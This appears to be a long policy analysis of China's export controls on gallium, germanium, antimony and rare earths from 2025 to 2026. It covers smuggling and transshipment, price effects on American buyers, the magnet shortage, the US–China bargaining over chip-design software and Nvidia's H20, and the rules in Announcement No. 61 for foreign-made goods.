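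According to Chinese customs records, Thailand and Mexico were among the three largest buyers of Chinese antimony in the first five months of 2025, although neither had been in the top ten in 2023. The most likely explanation is transshipment, meaning that traders sent the antimony through these countries to the United States to get around the ban.

Much of the Thai trade ran through Thai Unipet Industries, a subsidiary of the Chinese antimony producer Youngsun Chemicals. Unipet shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. Reuters found the shipments in 36 bills of lading, which list a ship's cargo and the parties to the sale. The buyer, Youngsun & Essen of Texas, had bought most of its antimony trioxide directly from Youngsun Chemicals before the ban.

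Bills of lading do not necessarily show where the raw material came from, so they do not prove that Unipet resold Chinese antimony. It might have processed metal from elsewhere. But a 27-fold increase in shipments from a country with almost no mines, just as Chinese sales to that country jumped, is hard to explain without Chinese metal.

Gallium is easier to hide because buyers need so little of it. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kg a month from China. That is 2.4 tonnes a year, roughly an eighth of the gallium that American manufacturers report using. Agents in China buy the metal from producers, and a shipping company relabels the parcels as iron, zinc or art supplies and sends them through another Asian country. Parker wanted 500 kg a month, but larger shipments would have attracted attention.

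American law allows buyers such as Parker to buy these metals from China. Nearly all the legal risk falls on the sellers and shippers.

### Why American imports rose while Chinese exports collapsed

Reuters expected American imports of all three metals in 2025 to match or exceed their level before the ban, though at higher prices. The USGS's full-year estimates match this forecast for gallium and antimony but not for germanium metal. The gallium price is the average value importers declared, and the germanium and antimony prices are European market prices. Schnebele, Tolcin and Klochko compiled the figures.

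| American imports | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal | 11 t | 25 t | $439 per kg | $580 per kg |
| Gallium arsenide wafers | 152 t | 110 t | not given | not given |
| Germanium metal | 21 t | 7 t | $1,991 per kg | $4,100 per kg |
| Germanium dioxide | 11 t | 17 t | $1,281 per kg | $2,500 per kg |
| Antimony oxide | 24,000 t | 39,000 t | $10.24 per lb (metal) | $25 per lb (metal) |

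CSIS found that China's exports of raw, unwrought gallium fell by 94% in 2025, yet American imports more than doubled. This was possible partly because the American market is small. The 25 tonnes that entered the United States were less than 3% of Chinese output in 2025, so a small amount of recycled, resold or smuggled metal is enough to supply the whole market.

Most US gallium imports came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, while China's share fell from about 38% in 2022 to less than 5%. These countries produce little or no primary gallium but recover it from semiconductor factory waste. CSIS concludes that the metal was probably recycled scrap, which would mean that much of it had left China in an earlier year.

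China also kept exporting some gallium to its other customers. The 94% fall applies only to unwrought metal, and exports of wrought gallium had held up under the licences. Total exports of both forms were erratic, dropping from about 5 tonnes in February 2025 to 0.3 tonnes in March, according to SMM's *China's Gallium Exports Plummet in March 2025* (2025). They recovered to 4.26 tonnes in June and 9.01 in July, according to SMM's *China's Gallium Exports Surge in July 2025 Amid Stringent Controls* (2025). Japan alone received 8,007 kg in January and February, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported. A Japanese or German refiner could purify this gallium and sell it on, and American customs might then record it as unwrought. Nobody has shown how much gallium took this route.

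American customs recorded some raw gallium from China until March 2025, although Chinese customs had recorded no exports to the United States since 2023. The records may differ because American statistics go by country of origin, so Chinese metal that passed through another country can still count as Chinese. After March, only one shipment of about 3 kg arrived.

The increase in American imports may also be smaller than it looks. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, has plants in Canada and the United States and probably moves metal between them, so customs may count some of it more than once. Manufacturers reported using 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, six tonnes less than the country imported, and their stocks did not grow. The difference may come from double counting or from metal that traders and other buyers stored.

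Redirected Chinese exports may explain some of the antimony that the United States imported after the ban. Chinese exports of antimony oxides had recovered to about half their earlier level before falling almost to zero in May 2025, so Chinese material was available to redirect for several months. But the oxide that came through Thailand and Mexico amounts to about 9,200 tonnes at an annual rate, less than a quarter of estimated American imports for 2025. Klochko's estimate for that year does not break imports down by country, and the source of the rest is unclear.

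The ban seems to have worked best on germanium. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. Since direct shipments from China had already stopped in 2023, the loss must have come mostly from other suppliers, such as Belgium and Germany. Those suppliers had less to sell, because China's germanium exports fell from 18,787 kg in the first nine months of 2024 to 7,520 kg in the same period of 2025. Belgium's purchases from China had grown after the 2023 licences but stopped in May 2025. These figures don't show whether refiners refused American customers out of fear or simply ran short of metal. Imports of germanium dioxide rose, probably because buyers expected new tariffs on goods from Canada, a major source.

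### The campaign against smuggling

On 9 May 2025 the Chinese government launched a campaign against mineral smuggling at a meeting in Shenzhen, a port city next to Hong Kong. The meeting brought together MOFCOM, the police, the state security ministry, customs, the country's highest court and the postal regulator (SMM, *The Office of the National Export Control Coordination Mechanism*, 2025). Officials met again three days later and promised to control strategic minerals "every step of the way", from tracking their movement inside the country to inspecting them at ports (Wang, *Nation strengthens control to stop illegal outflow of strategic minerals*, China Daily, 2025). American and Chinese negotiators were holding trade talks in Geneva at about the same time.

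James Hsiao, a partner at White & Case in Hong Kong, told Reuters that China's export-control laws apply to Chinese companies even when a deal takes place abroad, and that prosecutors can charge a seller who did not check carefully enough who the final user was. Serious cases count as smuggling and can bring more than five years in prison.

By 19 July MOFCOM was reporting several arrests and multiple investigations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Says It's Investigating, Arresting Illegal Exporters of Critical Minerals* (2025). But it also admitted that smuggling continued and that false declarations and transshipment were becoming harder to detect, according to TRT World's *China to tighten control on mineral smuggling over security fears*.

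The largest known case ended in December 2025, when a Shenzhen court sentenced 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots. The ringleader, Wang Wubin, received 12 years in prison and a fine of 1 million yuan, about $142,000. In February and March 2025, the group bought ingots and smuggled them out without export licences by hiding or misdeclaring them, according to The Star's *Chinese court sentences 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots* (2025). They smuggled more than 166 tonnes, worth roughly $9 million at that year's average price. Customs seized 96 tonnes, so about 70 tonnes apparently left the country.

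Enforcement continued after the truce because the licence requirement remained in force. China penalised at least 11 companies for illegal mineral exports in the first five months of 2026, according to Caixin's *China Steps Up Enforcement of Critical Mineral Export Controls* (2026). In May 2026, police in the port of Dalian detained two Japanese employees of a large Japanese company on suspicion of smuggling, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, a further MOFCOM announcement has allowed any person or organisation to report suspected violations (Mok, *Ministry of Commerce, Announcement No.26 of 2026*, 2026).

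These cases mostly involve people and companies inside China. They may well have deterred domestic sellers. Chinese antimony oxide exports fell to almost nothing from May 2025, the month the campaign began, which is consistent with deterrence, but MOFCOM could have caused the same drop by granting fewer licences. China has published no estimate of how much metal is still smuggled out, so the number of arrests and fines is weak evidence of how well the campaign works.

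### What the ban cost American buyers

The ban hurt American buyers mainly through higher prices. The added cost was largest for antimony, which USGS had left out of its forecast of the damage from a cut-off. Antimony's price had already nearly doubled between August and December 2024, to $18.10 per pound, before the ban could have had much effect. If the ban caused the whole rise from December to the 2025 average of $25, American importers paid about $660 million more for antimony oxide and metal that year. That estimate is probably too high, because the licences were still limiting supply to everyone and some importers buy at lower prices under long-term contracts.

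For gallium, the same kind of calculation gives only about $3.5 million, because importers paid $141 more per kilogram than in 2024 on 25 tonnes. The lost production that dominated the USGS forecast does not appear in the gallium figures either, as manufacturers used slightly more gallium in 2025 than in 2024. The forecast assumed that Chinese metal would stop reaching everyone outside China, but some buyers still received it.

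Some companies did run short. Makers of infrared optics, who need germanium metal, have had particular trouble getting it, according to an Argus analyst quoted by Kitco. A source at one optics company said many customers were willing to pay current prices but there was not enough metal. Producers of gallium arsenide wafers also lost American sales. AXT, which makes wafers in China, said in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that it had received no permits to export gallium arsenide to the United States, although it had generally obtained them for Asia and Europe. American imports of the wafers fell by about a quarter in 2025, but they had fallen much further in 2023.

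The ban failed as an embargo on gallium and antimony. It raised their prices and sent the trade through middlemen, in one case apparently through a subsidiary of the Chinese company that had previously supplied the same American buyer. Americans could still buy whatever came through. Where supply fell sharply, as with germanium metal, China was also selling much less to the countries that supply the United States.

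## The rare-earth licences of April 2025

China imposed its next round of mineral controls in response to tariffs rather than chip restrictions. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced what he called reciprocal tariffs on imports from around the world, including an extra 34% on Chinese goods that raised the American total to 54%. Two days later China announced an extra 34% tariff on all American goods, and MOFCOM began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and some magnets containing them. China had taken a similar but smaller step in February, when it began requiring licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum on the day a 10% American tariff took effect.

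The main American chip restriction of that spring, a licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, came after the rare-earth licences, so it cannot have caused them. The H20 was an AI chip designed for the Chinese market and weaker than Nvidia's best products. But the rare-earth shortage that followed the licences was bad enough that, within three months, the United States had lifted some restrictions on chip technology to end it.

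### What needed a licence

*Announcement No. 18 of 2025*, from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires export licences for products containing any of seven elements: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The controls cover the metals, their alloys, oxides and compounds, and "targets", the plates and tubes from which manufacturers deposit thin films. They also cover samarium-cobalt permanent magnets and neodymium-iron-boron permanent magnets with added terbium or dysprosium. Neodymium magnets without either of those two elements are not on the list.

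The rule took effect on the day MOFCOM issued it, so buyers could not stock up first. It applied to every destination and did not name the United States. The ministry gave its usual reasons of national security and non-proliferation. Exporters also had to state on their customs forms whether their goods were controlled. If customs officers doubted the answer, they would hold the shipment until they had settled the question.

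That last provision stopped many magnets that needed no licence. All neodymium magnets share one customs code, so an officer cannot tell from the code whether a box contains dysprosium. SMM (2025) considers this the main reason exports kept falling in May.

### The magnet shortage

Magnet exports halved in April and again in May, when they reached their lowest monthly level since February 2020. The figures below come from Chinese customs. Gulf Daily News reported the May figures, and April's are calculated from the 52.9% fall between the two months. The later figures are from Profit's *China’s rare earth magnet exports to U.S. jump 660% in June* (2025), Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025) and Keen and Georges's *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026* (2026).

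| Month in 2025 | Chinese magnet exports | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| April | about 2,630 t | Licences begin |
| May | 1,238 t | Tariff pause in Geneva; American limits on chip-design software |
| June | 3,188 t | London talks; agreement on licences |
| July | more than in June | End of the software limits; return of the H20 |
| August | 6,146 t | Longer tariff pause |
| September | 5,774 t | Phone call between Trump and Xi |
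| December | 5,952 t | First months of the truce |

American buyers received 46 tonnes of Chinese magnets in May, about 8% of their usual monthly supply. They had averaged 586 tonnes a month from 2022 to 2024, according to Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026). In June they received 353 tonnes.

In the first nine months of 2025, China's total magnet exports were only 7.5% lower than a year earlier. The drop of about 3,200 tonnes was smaller than the shortfall in May alone, so higher exports in other months made up part of the loss. Factories suffered because the magnets arrived late and stocks were limited. On 4 June the European car-parts association CLEPA reported that several production lines and plants in Europe had already closed, and it expected more to follow within weeks as stocks ran out. Its members and others had submitted hundreds of licence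 applications since early April, and China had approved about a quarter, according to CLEPA's *Urgent action needed as China's export restrictions on rare earths disrupt European* (2025).

Ford's Explorer plant in Chicago was the best-known American case. It stopped for a week in May, and an Indiana congressman, Frank Mrvan, told a House hearing that the company lacked critical minerals for its braking systems. The loss was probably smaller than a week's stoppage suggests, since Ford had moved planned downtime forward, according to Argus' *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant*. But on 13 June Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, called the supply "hand-to-mouth" (Fortune, 2025), and two weeks later he said that magnet shortages had shut Ford factories in the previous three weeks.

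Getting a licence took months. Joe Stupfel, who runs the American company Dexter Magnetic Technologies, said it took about 45 days to get the supplier's paperwork right and about 45 more to receive any licence. By the end of June, Dexter, whose customers include some in defence, had received five of the 180 licences it needed, all for non-military uses. *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* (Amann, Piovaccari, Chen et al., 2025) also reported that approvals for European car suppliers had by then risen from 25% to 60%.

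Companies told the Financial Times that MOFCOM's demands for commercial information included confidential customer lists (reprinted in Vietnam Agriculture, 2025). According to LatestLY, the ministry could also ask for pictures of products and facilities and for details of past business relationships. By October, German companies were giving Chinese officials supply-chain information that the German government did not have and could not demand, according to Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (2025).

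A backlog probably caused some of the delay. MOFCOM was running a new system, procedures differed between provinces, and European companies waited too, although the tariff war was with the United States. But Amann and colleagues found that applications with American end users took longer or got lower priority. A European official also told them that China was approving the "bare minimum" that European firms needed to keep their plants running. If that is accurate, officials were rationing the magnets as well as struggling with the paperwork.

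Exports of raw materials recovered much less than magnet exports. Wachtmeister found that dysprosium oxide exports did not restart in any quantity until August, and that almost all of them went to South Korea. After the first three months of controls, average monthly exports of dysprosium oxide were 29% below their earlier level and those of yttrium oxide were 50% below, while magnet exports were 25% above. The European price of dysprosium oxide rose by as much as 289%. China had similarly restricted exports of raw gallium while allowing exports of processed forms.

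Some European companies also missed out on the recovery. In September the EU Chamber of Commerce in China said officials had approved fewer than a quarter of the roughly 140 applications it had been involved with, according to StratNews Global. Companies are more likely to ask the chamber for help when an application is stuck, so the overall approval rate was probably higher.

### The Geneva pause

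By 11 April the United States had raised its duties on Chinese goods to 145%, and China had raised its duties on American goods to 125%. In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments agreed to cut their reciprocal tariffs to 10% for 90 days. China also promised to "suspend or cancel non-tariff countermeasures against the US" dating from 2 April or later, according to SMM's *Joint Statement on China US Economic and Trade Talks in Geneva* (2025).

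It was unclear whether this covered the rare-earth licences. They were recent enough, and China had announced them together with its retaliation against the tariffs. But Shivaprasad, Lv and Jackson pointed out in *Snapshot of China's mineral export controls after trade war truce* that the licences applied to every country and did not mention the United States. On that reading, they were not a countermeasure against the US.

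Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, was asked on Fox News whether China would lift the rare-earth restrictions and replied that "the Chinese have agreed to remove those countermeasures". *China isn’t getting rid of its controls over rare earths* (Gan, 2025) reports that MOFCOM took American firms off two of its blacklists but announced no change to the licences. Jon Hykawy, a rare-earths consultant, suspected that Greer was describing his hopes rather than what the negotiators had agreed. Baskaran, of CSIS, expected the licences to stay for a long time because they let China decide at any moment which companies and countries get its magnets.

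Trump accused China of breaking the agreement. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* suggests instead that China stayed in the deal but used slow licensing to bring the Americans back to negotiations. The Geneva wording made this easy because China had promised to remove measures but not to approve a specific number of licences by a specific date.

### The limits on chip-design software

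In late May the Trump administration sought leverage of its own by restricting exports to China. Over six days, BIS wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out and check chips. The letters required a licence for any sale in which a party was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). American officials imposed similar requirements on jet-engine technology, nuclear materials and ethane, a component of natural gas that Chinese plants turn into plastics. Tankers full of ethane sat idle at American ports.

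BIS told Cadence that its shipments posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason on CNBC on 11 June, saying that China had played its card, the magnets, and that the United States had answered with its own to show that it could "annoy you back equally". Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that the Commerce Department issued some of the new limits without telling other agencies that normally take part in such decisions, and that none of the limits seemed intended to last.

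### From London to the licence agreement

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London four days later. That morning Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said he expected the two sides to shake hands, the United States to ease its export controls immediately, and China to release rare earths "in volume". Hassett said the United States was offering to ease controls on semiconductors other than Nvidia's most advanced products, in which he included the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls in Exchange for China Easing* (2025).

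Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate committee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025) reports that he cited the new limits on the H20 as proof that the administration was doing the opposite. Bessent's denial is compatible with Hassett's statement only if "chips" excludes chip-design software.

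The terms remained vague until 26 and 27 June, when both governments confirmed an agreement. CSIS's *London Calling* summarises it as faster Chinese licensing in exchange for the removal of recent American export controls and continued access for Chinese students to American universities. MOFCOM said that China would approve applications that met its conditions and that the United States would cancel "a series of restrictive measures" accordingly (S&P Global, 2025). Bessent now described a trade too, telling Fox Business that the United States had "held back some vital supplies" while the magnets were slow to arrive (*Treasury secretary reveals 'peace deals' with China*).

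The United States carried out its side of the exchange within a week. On 2 July Synopsys received a letter cancelling the restrictions on chip-design software with immediate effect (Synopsys, 2025). Siemens confirmed on 3 July that its restrictions had also been lifted and that it had resumed sales to Chinese customers (Ma and Zhong, 2025). On 4 July, according to CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, MOFCOM said that the United States would again sell chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines to China as part of carrying out the London agreement.

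### Was the H20 part of the deal?

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the American government had assured it of licences to resume selling the H20 in China. Lutnick and Bessent presented this as part of the magnet deal. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Lutnick told Reuters the next day, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025). Bessent called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. On 23 July Lutnick said that the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls in exchange for looser restrictions on magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

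MOFCOM disagreed in a statement of 18 July, which Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) translates in full. The ministry said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and that Washington had "taken the initiative" to allow H20 sales.

The earlier record supports the Chinese account. Hassett had ruled out the H20 on the day the London talks began, and the most advanced Nvidia chips were not up for negotiation there, according to Transport Topics. MOFCOM's list of 4 July did not include the H20. Magnet shipments to the United States had already risen more than sevenfold in June, before anyone announced the H20's return. Bessent told the Senate in June that chips were not for trade, though in July he called the controls a negotiating chip.

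A White House meeting may also explain the timing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump there on 10 July, four days before the company's announcement, according to Rhodium Group. The New York Times reported that Trump had made up his mind by the end of the meeting. American officials also gave reasons unrelated to magnets. Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent argued that Huawei already had an equivalent chip.

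Each government had something to gain from its version. By calling the H20 a concession, American officials could present the sale as a trade for magnets while critics in Congress were calling it a gift to China. By calling it an American initiative, China could maintain that it owed nothing in return. MOFCOM used the same statement to demand further rollbacks and to complain about new American guidance against Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Neither government published the details of the London agreement, so Lutnick may have been describing a private assurance. On the public evidence, the H20 was probably not one of the agreed terms, and American officials only later described it as one. Fortune still described Chinese pressure as a likely influence on the decision, which is plausible because the administration wanted magnet shipments to continue.

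The American account did some damage whether or not it was true. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on two House committees, pointed out that the administration had justified the H20 controls in April on national-security grounds. In June Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that his agency imposed controls only for security and foreign-policy reasons. In their letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), they argued that the administration had either given up a real security measure in exchange for trade benefits or invented one for leverage. They also warned that allies might doubt American sincerity the next time Washington asked them to restrict sales to China. In August Bessent said the H20 was negotiable because it raised no security issue, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), but this does not explain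 why the chip had needed controls in April.

### Minerals for chip restrictions

The software agreement is the first clear case of China trading minerals for relief from chip restrictions, and this conclusion does not depend on the H20. China's licences of 2023 and 2024 had won no visible concession. In June 2025 both governments described an exchange, each made its own steps conditional on the other's, and the American steps followed within days. One of them lifted a limit on chip technology that BIS had justified by the risk of military use. In 2018 Trump had also relaxed an export control during trade talks, lifting a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, but he did that at Xi's personal request, not in exchange for minerals.

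The United States lifted only the measures it had imposed in May, after the magnet shortage began. Its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking tools from 2022 to 2024 stayed in place. On paper China conceded even less, because it kept the licence requirement and promised only to process applications faster.

The bargaining probably also delayed new American restrictions. BIS had drafted a rule to extend its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies but did not issue it until September. Even before the London talks, officials were debating how to time such measures to avoid disrupting the negotiations. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, took no position on whether the software limits mattered for security, but he worried that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China and others would keep pushing.

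### What remains in force

The April licences are still in force. The Busan truce of October 2025 suspended a much wider set of rules that MOFCOM had announced three weeks earlier, but the April restrictions appeared to remain, according to *China’s October rare earth exports rise 9% from September* (Howe, 2025). The same was true in November 2026, when China extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. The general licences that MOFCOM now grants to selected exporters do not replace the April system, according to TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences*.

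The licensing system now causes magnet buyers delay and uncertainty more than shortage. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, found that the licences barely reduced China's magnet exports over 2025 as a whole, and that British companies' biggest problem was late delivery. American buyers have fared worse, receiving an average of 479 tonnes a month in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth less than in 2022 to 2024. The tonnage excludes magnets inside finished products, which American companies may be importing instead. Greer called China's compliance with the truce on rare earths "not perfect".

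Yttrium is much scarcer. Manufacturers use it in chipmaking and to protect the blades of jet engines and gas turbines. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide in 2026 have run at about two-fifths of their average for 2023 and 2024 (Kern 2026, *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*). Almost none of these exports have gone to Japan, which faces further Chinese restrictions. A tonne costs about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. The Australian company Lynas does not expect to produce yttrium at its Malaysian plant until 2028.

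American chip companies have also had trouble getting licences for scandium, which goes into 5G chips for phones and base stations. An American official told Reuters that "it is precisely the semi industry being targeted", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (2026). The licensing procedure would make such targeting easy, because exporters must name the end user even when they sell through a distributor. But the yttrium shortage has also affected turbine makers, so some of the chipmakers' difficulty may come from a general shortage of the controlled elements.

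## The rules of October 2025 for goods made outside China

Three months after the London agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule it had held back during the talks. The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist. Sellers need a licence to supply restricted goods to a listed organisation, and BIS's stated policy is generally to presume denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Previously, a listed company's subsidiary could usually keep buying unless BIS had listed it too. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) applied the restrictions automatically to any company in which one or more listed firms hold at least 50%.

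According to White & Case's *BIS implements “Affiliates Rule” (a 50% rule) applicable to Entity List* (2025), the rule also covered subsidiaries of firms on the American list of military end users and of certain sanctioned owners. BIS allowed some transactions with the newly restricted companies to continue until 28 November. In an essay published in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade-law professor in Beijing, counted just over 1,100 mainland Chinese organisations on the Entity List and estimated that the rule raised the number of restricted organisations to many thousands.

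The two governments held trade talks in Madrid on 14 and 15 September, and Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 19 September. Bessent had reportedly promised after the Madrid talks that the United States would add no new technology restrictions, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. MOFCOM condemned the Affiliates Rule about an hour after BIS announced it and said that China would take "necessary measures". On 9 October, the first working day after a national holiday, the ministry issued six announcements on export controls. The start dates below come from CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* (2025).

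| Announcement | What needed a licence | Start date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond powder, and equipment for making them | 8 November |
| No. 56 | Equipment and raw materials for producing rare earths | 8 November |
| No. 57 | Five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
| No. 58 | High-performance lithium batteries, cathode and graphite anode materials, and equipment for making them | 8 November |
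| No. 61 | Certain rare earths, magnets and targets traded between other countries | 9 October for goods of Chinese origin, 1 December for foreign-made goods |
| No. 62 | Technology for mining, refining and recycling rare earths and for making magnets | 9 October |

China had controlled seven of the 17 rare earths since April, and No. 57 would have raised the number under licence to 12. The remaining five include neodymium and praseodymium, which make up most of the rare-earth content of a strong magnet.

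Announcement No. 62 made it harder for other countries to build rare-earth industries of their own. China had already banned exports of much of this technology in 2023, but under the older rules only a transfer across the border counted as an export. The announcement required a Chinese company to get a licence even to share the technology with a foreign colleague inside China. Sellers of uncontrolled goods also needed a licence if they knew the goods would help a foreign rare-earth plant. Squire Patton Boggs (2025), a law firm, adds that Chinese citizens could not give such plants any substantive help without a licence, much as American rules stop Americans from helping Chinese makers of advanced chips. A Chinese engineer might have needed permission to repair a furnace at a refinery in Malaysia.

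On the same day, China barred 14 foreign organisations from trading with it. Most were defence companies, but one was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them. In 2024 it had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in a Huawei AI processor, and its report led to an American investigation of TSMC.

### Announcement No. 61, clause by clause

Announcement No. 61, which CSET has translated as MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), has an annex that lists the goods in two parts. The materials list has 13 entries: the seven metals that have required export licences since April, four of their alloys, and the oxides of dysprosium and terbium. The products list covers the same magnets as the April controls, parts and modules that contain them, and sputtering targets for depositing thin films.

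A foreign company needed a Chinese licence to export these goods to any country except China in three situations:

- Under the content rule, a foreign-made item on the products list needed a licence if Chinese goods from the materials list made up at least 0.1% of its value.
- Under the technology rule, any item on either list needed a licence if a foreign plant had made it with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling.
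- Under the origin rule, any item on either list needed a licence if it came from China in the first place. A trader in Rotterdam would have had to apply before reselling Chinese terbium oxide to an American buyer.

In the Chinese original, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the technology rule applies whether or not the goods contain Chinese rare earths. The English translation limits the rule to goods that do. Under the original, a magnet made entirely from Australian rare earths would have needed a licence if the factory used a Chinese process.

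Under the announcement, MOFCOM would in principle refuse applications to export to foreign military users, to firms on its export control list or watch list, and to subsidiaries in which those firms hold 50% or more. It would also, in principle, refuse applications for goods that might be used for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes, or to improve military potential.

Officials would decide case by case on exports for developing or making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips of 256 layers or more. They would do the same for the equipment and materials for making such chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. The chip limits are almost identical to those in the American restrictions, as Geopolitechs points out. Exporters could ship goods for medical emergencies or disaster relief without a licence and report to the ministry within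 ten working days.

Every seller also had to give the next buyer a "Declaration of Compliance" stating what percentage of the item's value came from Chinese rare earths. A Chinese exporter of dysprosium metal would enter 100%. A German magnet maker would then calculate its own figure and give it to the motor maker, which would do the same for its customers.

MOFCOM did not mention the Affiliates Rule when it explained the announcement. According to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), the spokesperson said the reason was that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users, called the range of goods limited, and promised licences for exports that met the rules. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) says the clause on subsidiaries appears to be a direct response to the American rule, and the wording supports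 this reading. No Chinese export control had contained a 50% test before, and this one came ten days after BIS adopted its own.

### Which goods needed a licence

Suppose a factory in Germany makes a $10 magnet containing 5 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.5% of the magnet's value, above the 0.1% threshold, so the factory needs a Chinese licence to ship the magnet to France, but not to China. If the dysprosium came from Australia, the content rule would not apply, though the technology rule still might.

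Motors are harder, because the result depends on their price. All the prices in this table are invented.

| Shipped from Germany to France | Price | Chinese dysprosium | Share of value | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $10 | $0.05 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Small motor with one such magnet | $40 | $0.05 | 0.125% | Yes |
| Large motor with one such magnet | $200 | $0.05 | 0.025% | No |
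| Large motor with eight such magnets | $200 | $0.40 | 0.2% | Yes |

A motor may fall outside the rule even if it passes the threshold. In April, MOFCOM answered common questions about its first rare-earth licences. It said magnets in simple shapes such as rings and tiles needed a licence, but motors, speakers and headphones did not, because they had gone through "deep processing". In later answers, it also exempted rotors and stators, the magnet-bearing parts of a motor.

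CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, warned in *中国によるレアアース関連貨物及び技術の輸出管理規制の強化について* (2025) that these exemptions might not carry over. The October text expressly lists parts, components and modules, which the April list did not. *China Tightens Controls On Rare Earths* (2025), by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, still relied on the April answers. It took the practical test to be whether someone could remove the rare-earth part and use it for something else.

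CISTEC's warning fits the October wording better. If motors were exempt, it is hard to see which parts and modules the new entry would cover. But that reading would have had an odd result, because a Chinese factory could have shipped a motor to Germany without a licence under the April rules, while the German buyer would have needed one to send the same motor on to France.

The form that sellers had to pass on applies the threshold to any item that "can be used independently". If that means the product as sold, the $200 motor with one magnet is exempt. If it also means usable units inside the product, the magnet still counts at 0.5%, whatever the motor's price. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) advised companies to check the threshold for each independently usable item. The form also sets the limit at "more than 0.1%", while the announcement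 sets it at 0.1% or more.

A finished chip probably needed no licence, even if a Taiwanese factory had used a controlled target to deposit a film of scandium alloy on it. The products list includes the target, but it includes parts and modules only under magnets, so it does not cover the chip. The form could be read more widely, since it refers to raw materials for "another item". Even then, the scandium would be worth far less than 0.1% of the chip's value, because a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a chip of one square millimetre weighs a few millionths of a gram.

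Tom's Hardware's *Trump strikes back at China with a 100 percent tariff* (2025) reported that the policy covered any product containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths, which goes well beyond the list.

The rules would have given China influence over chips through the supplies that chip factories buy. A Japanese company making a scandium target from Chinese metal would have needed a licence to send it to Taiwan, and if the target was for a factory making 14-nanometre chips, the application would have gone to case-by-case review. Spare parts for chipmaking machines could also have needed licences. In a machine that costs $200 million, Chinese materials on the list would have had to be worth $200,000 to reach the threshold, but in a $20,000 replacement module with a magnet in it, $20 would have been enough. ASML was lobbying Dutch and American officials for alternatives within days, according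 to a source quoted by Geopolitechs.

### What lawyers could not settle

Lawyers found other gaps in the text. Squire Patton Boggs could not tell whether "export" included a sale between two companies in the same country. In *中国におけるレアアース輸出管理の新たな動向* (2026), written for JETRO, the Japanese government's trade-promotion agency, lawyers found that the rules gave no method for calculating the 0.1%. Dysprosium has at times cost far more in Europe than in China, so a motor near the limit might need a licence if the factory valued the metal at the European price but not if it used the Chinese price.

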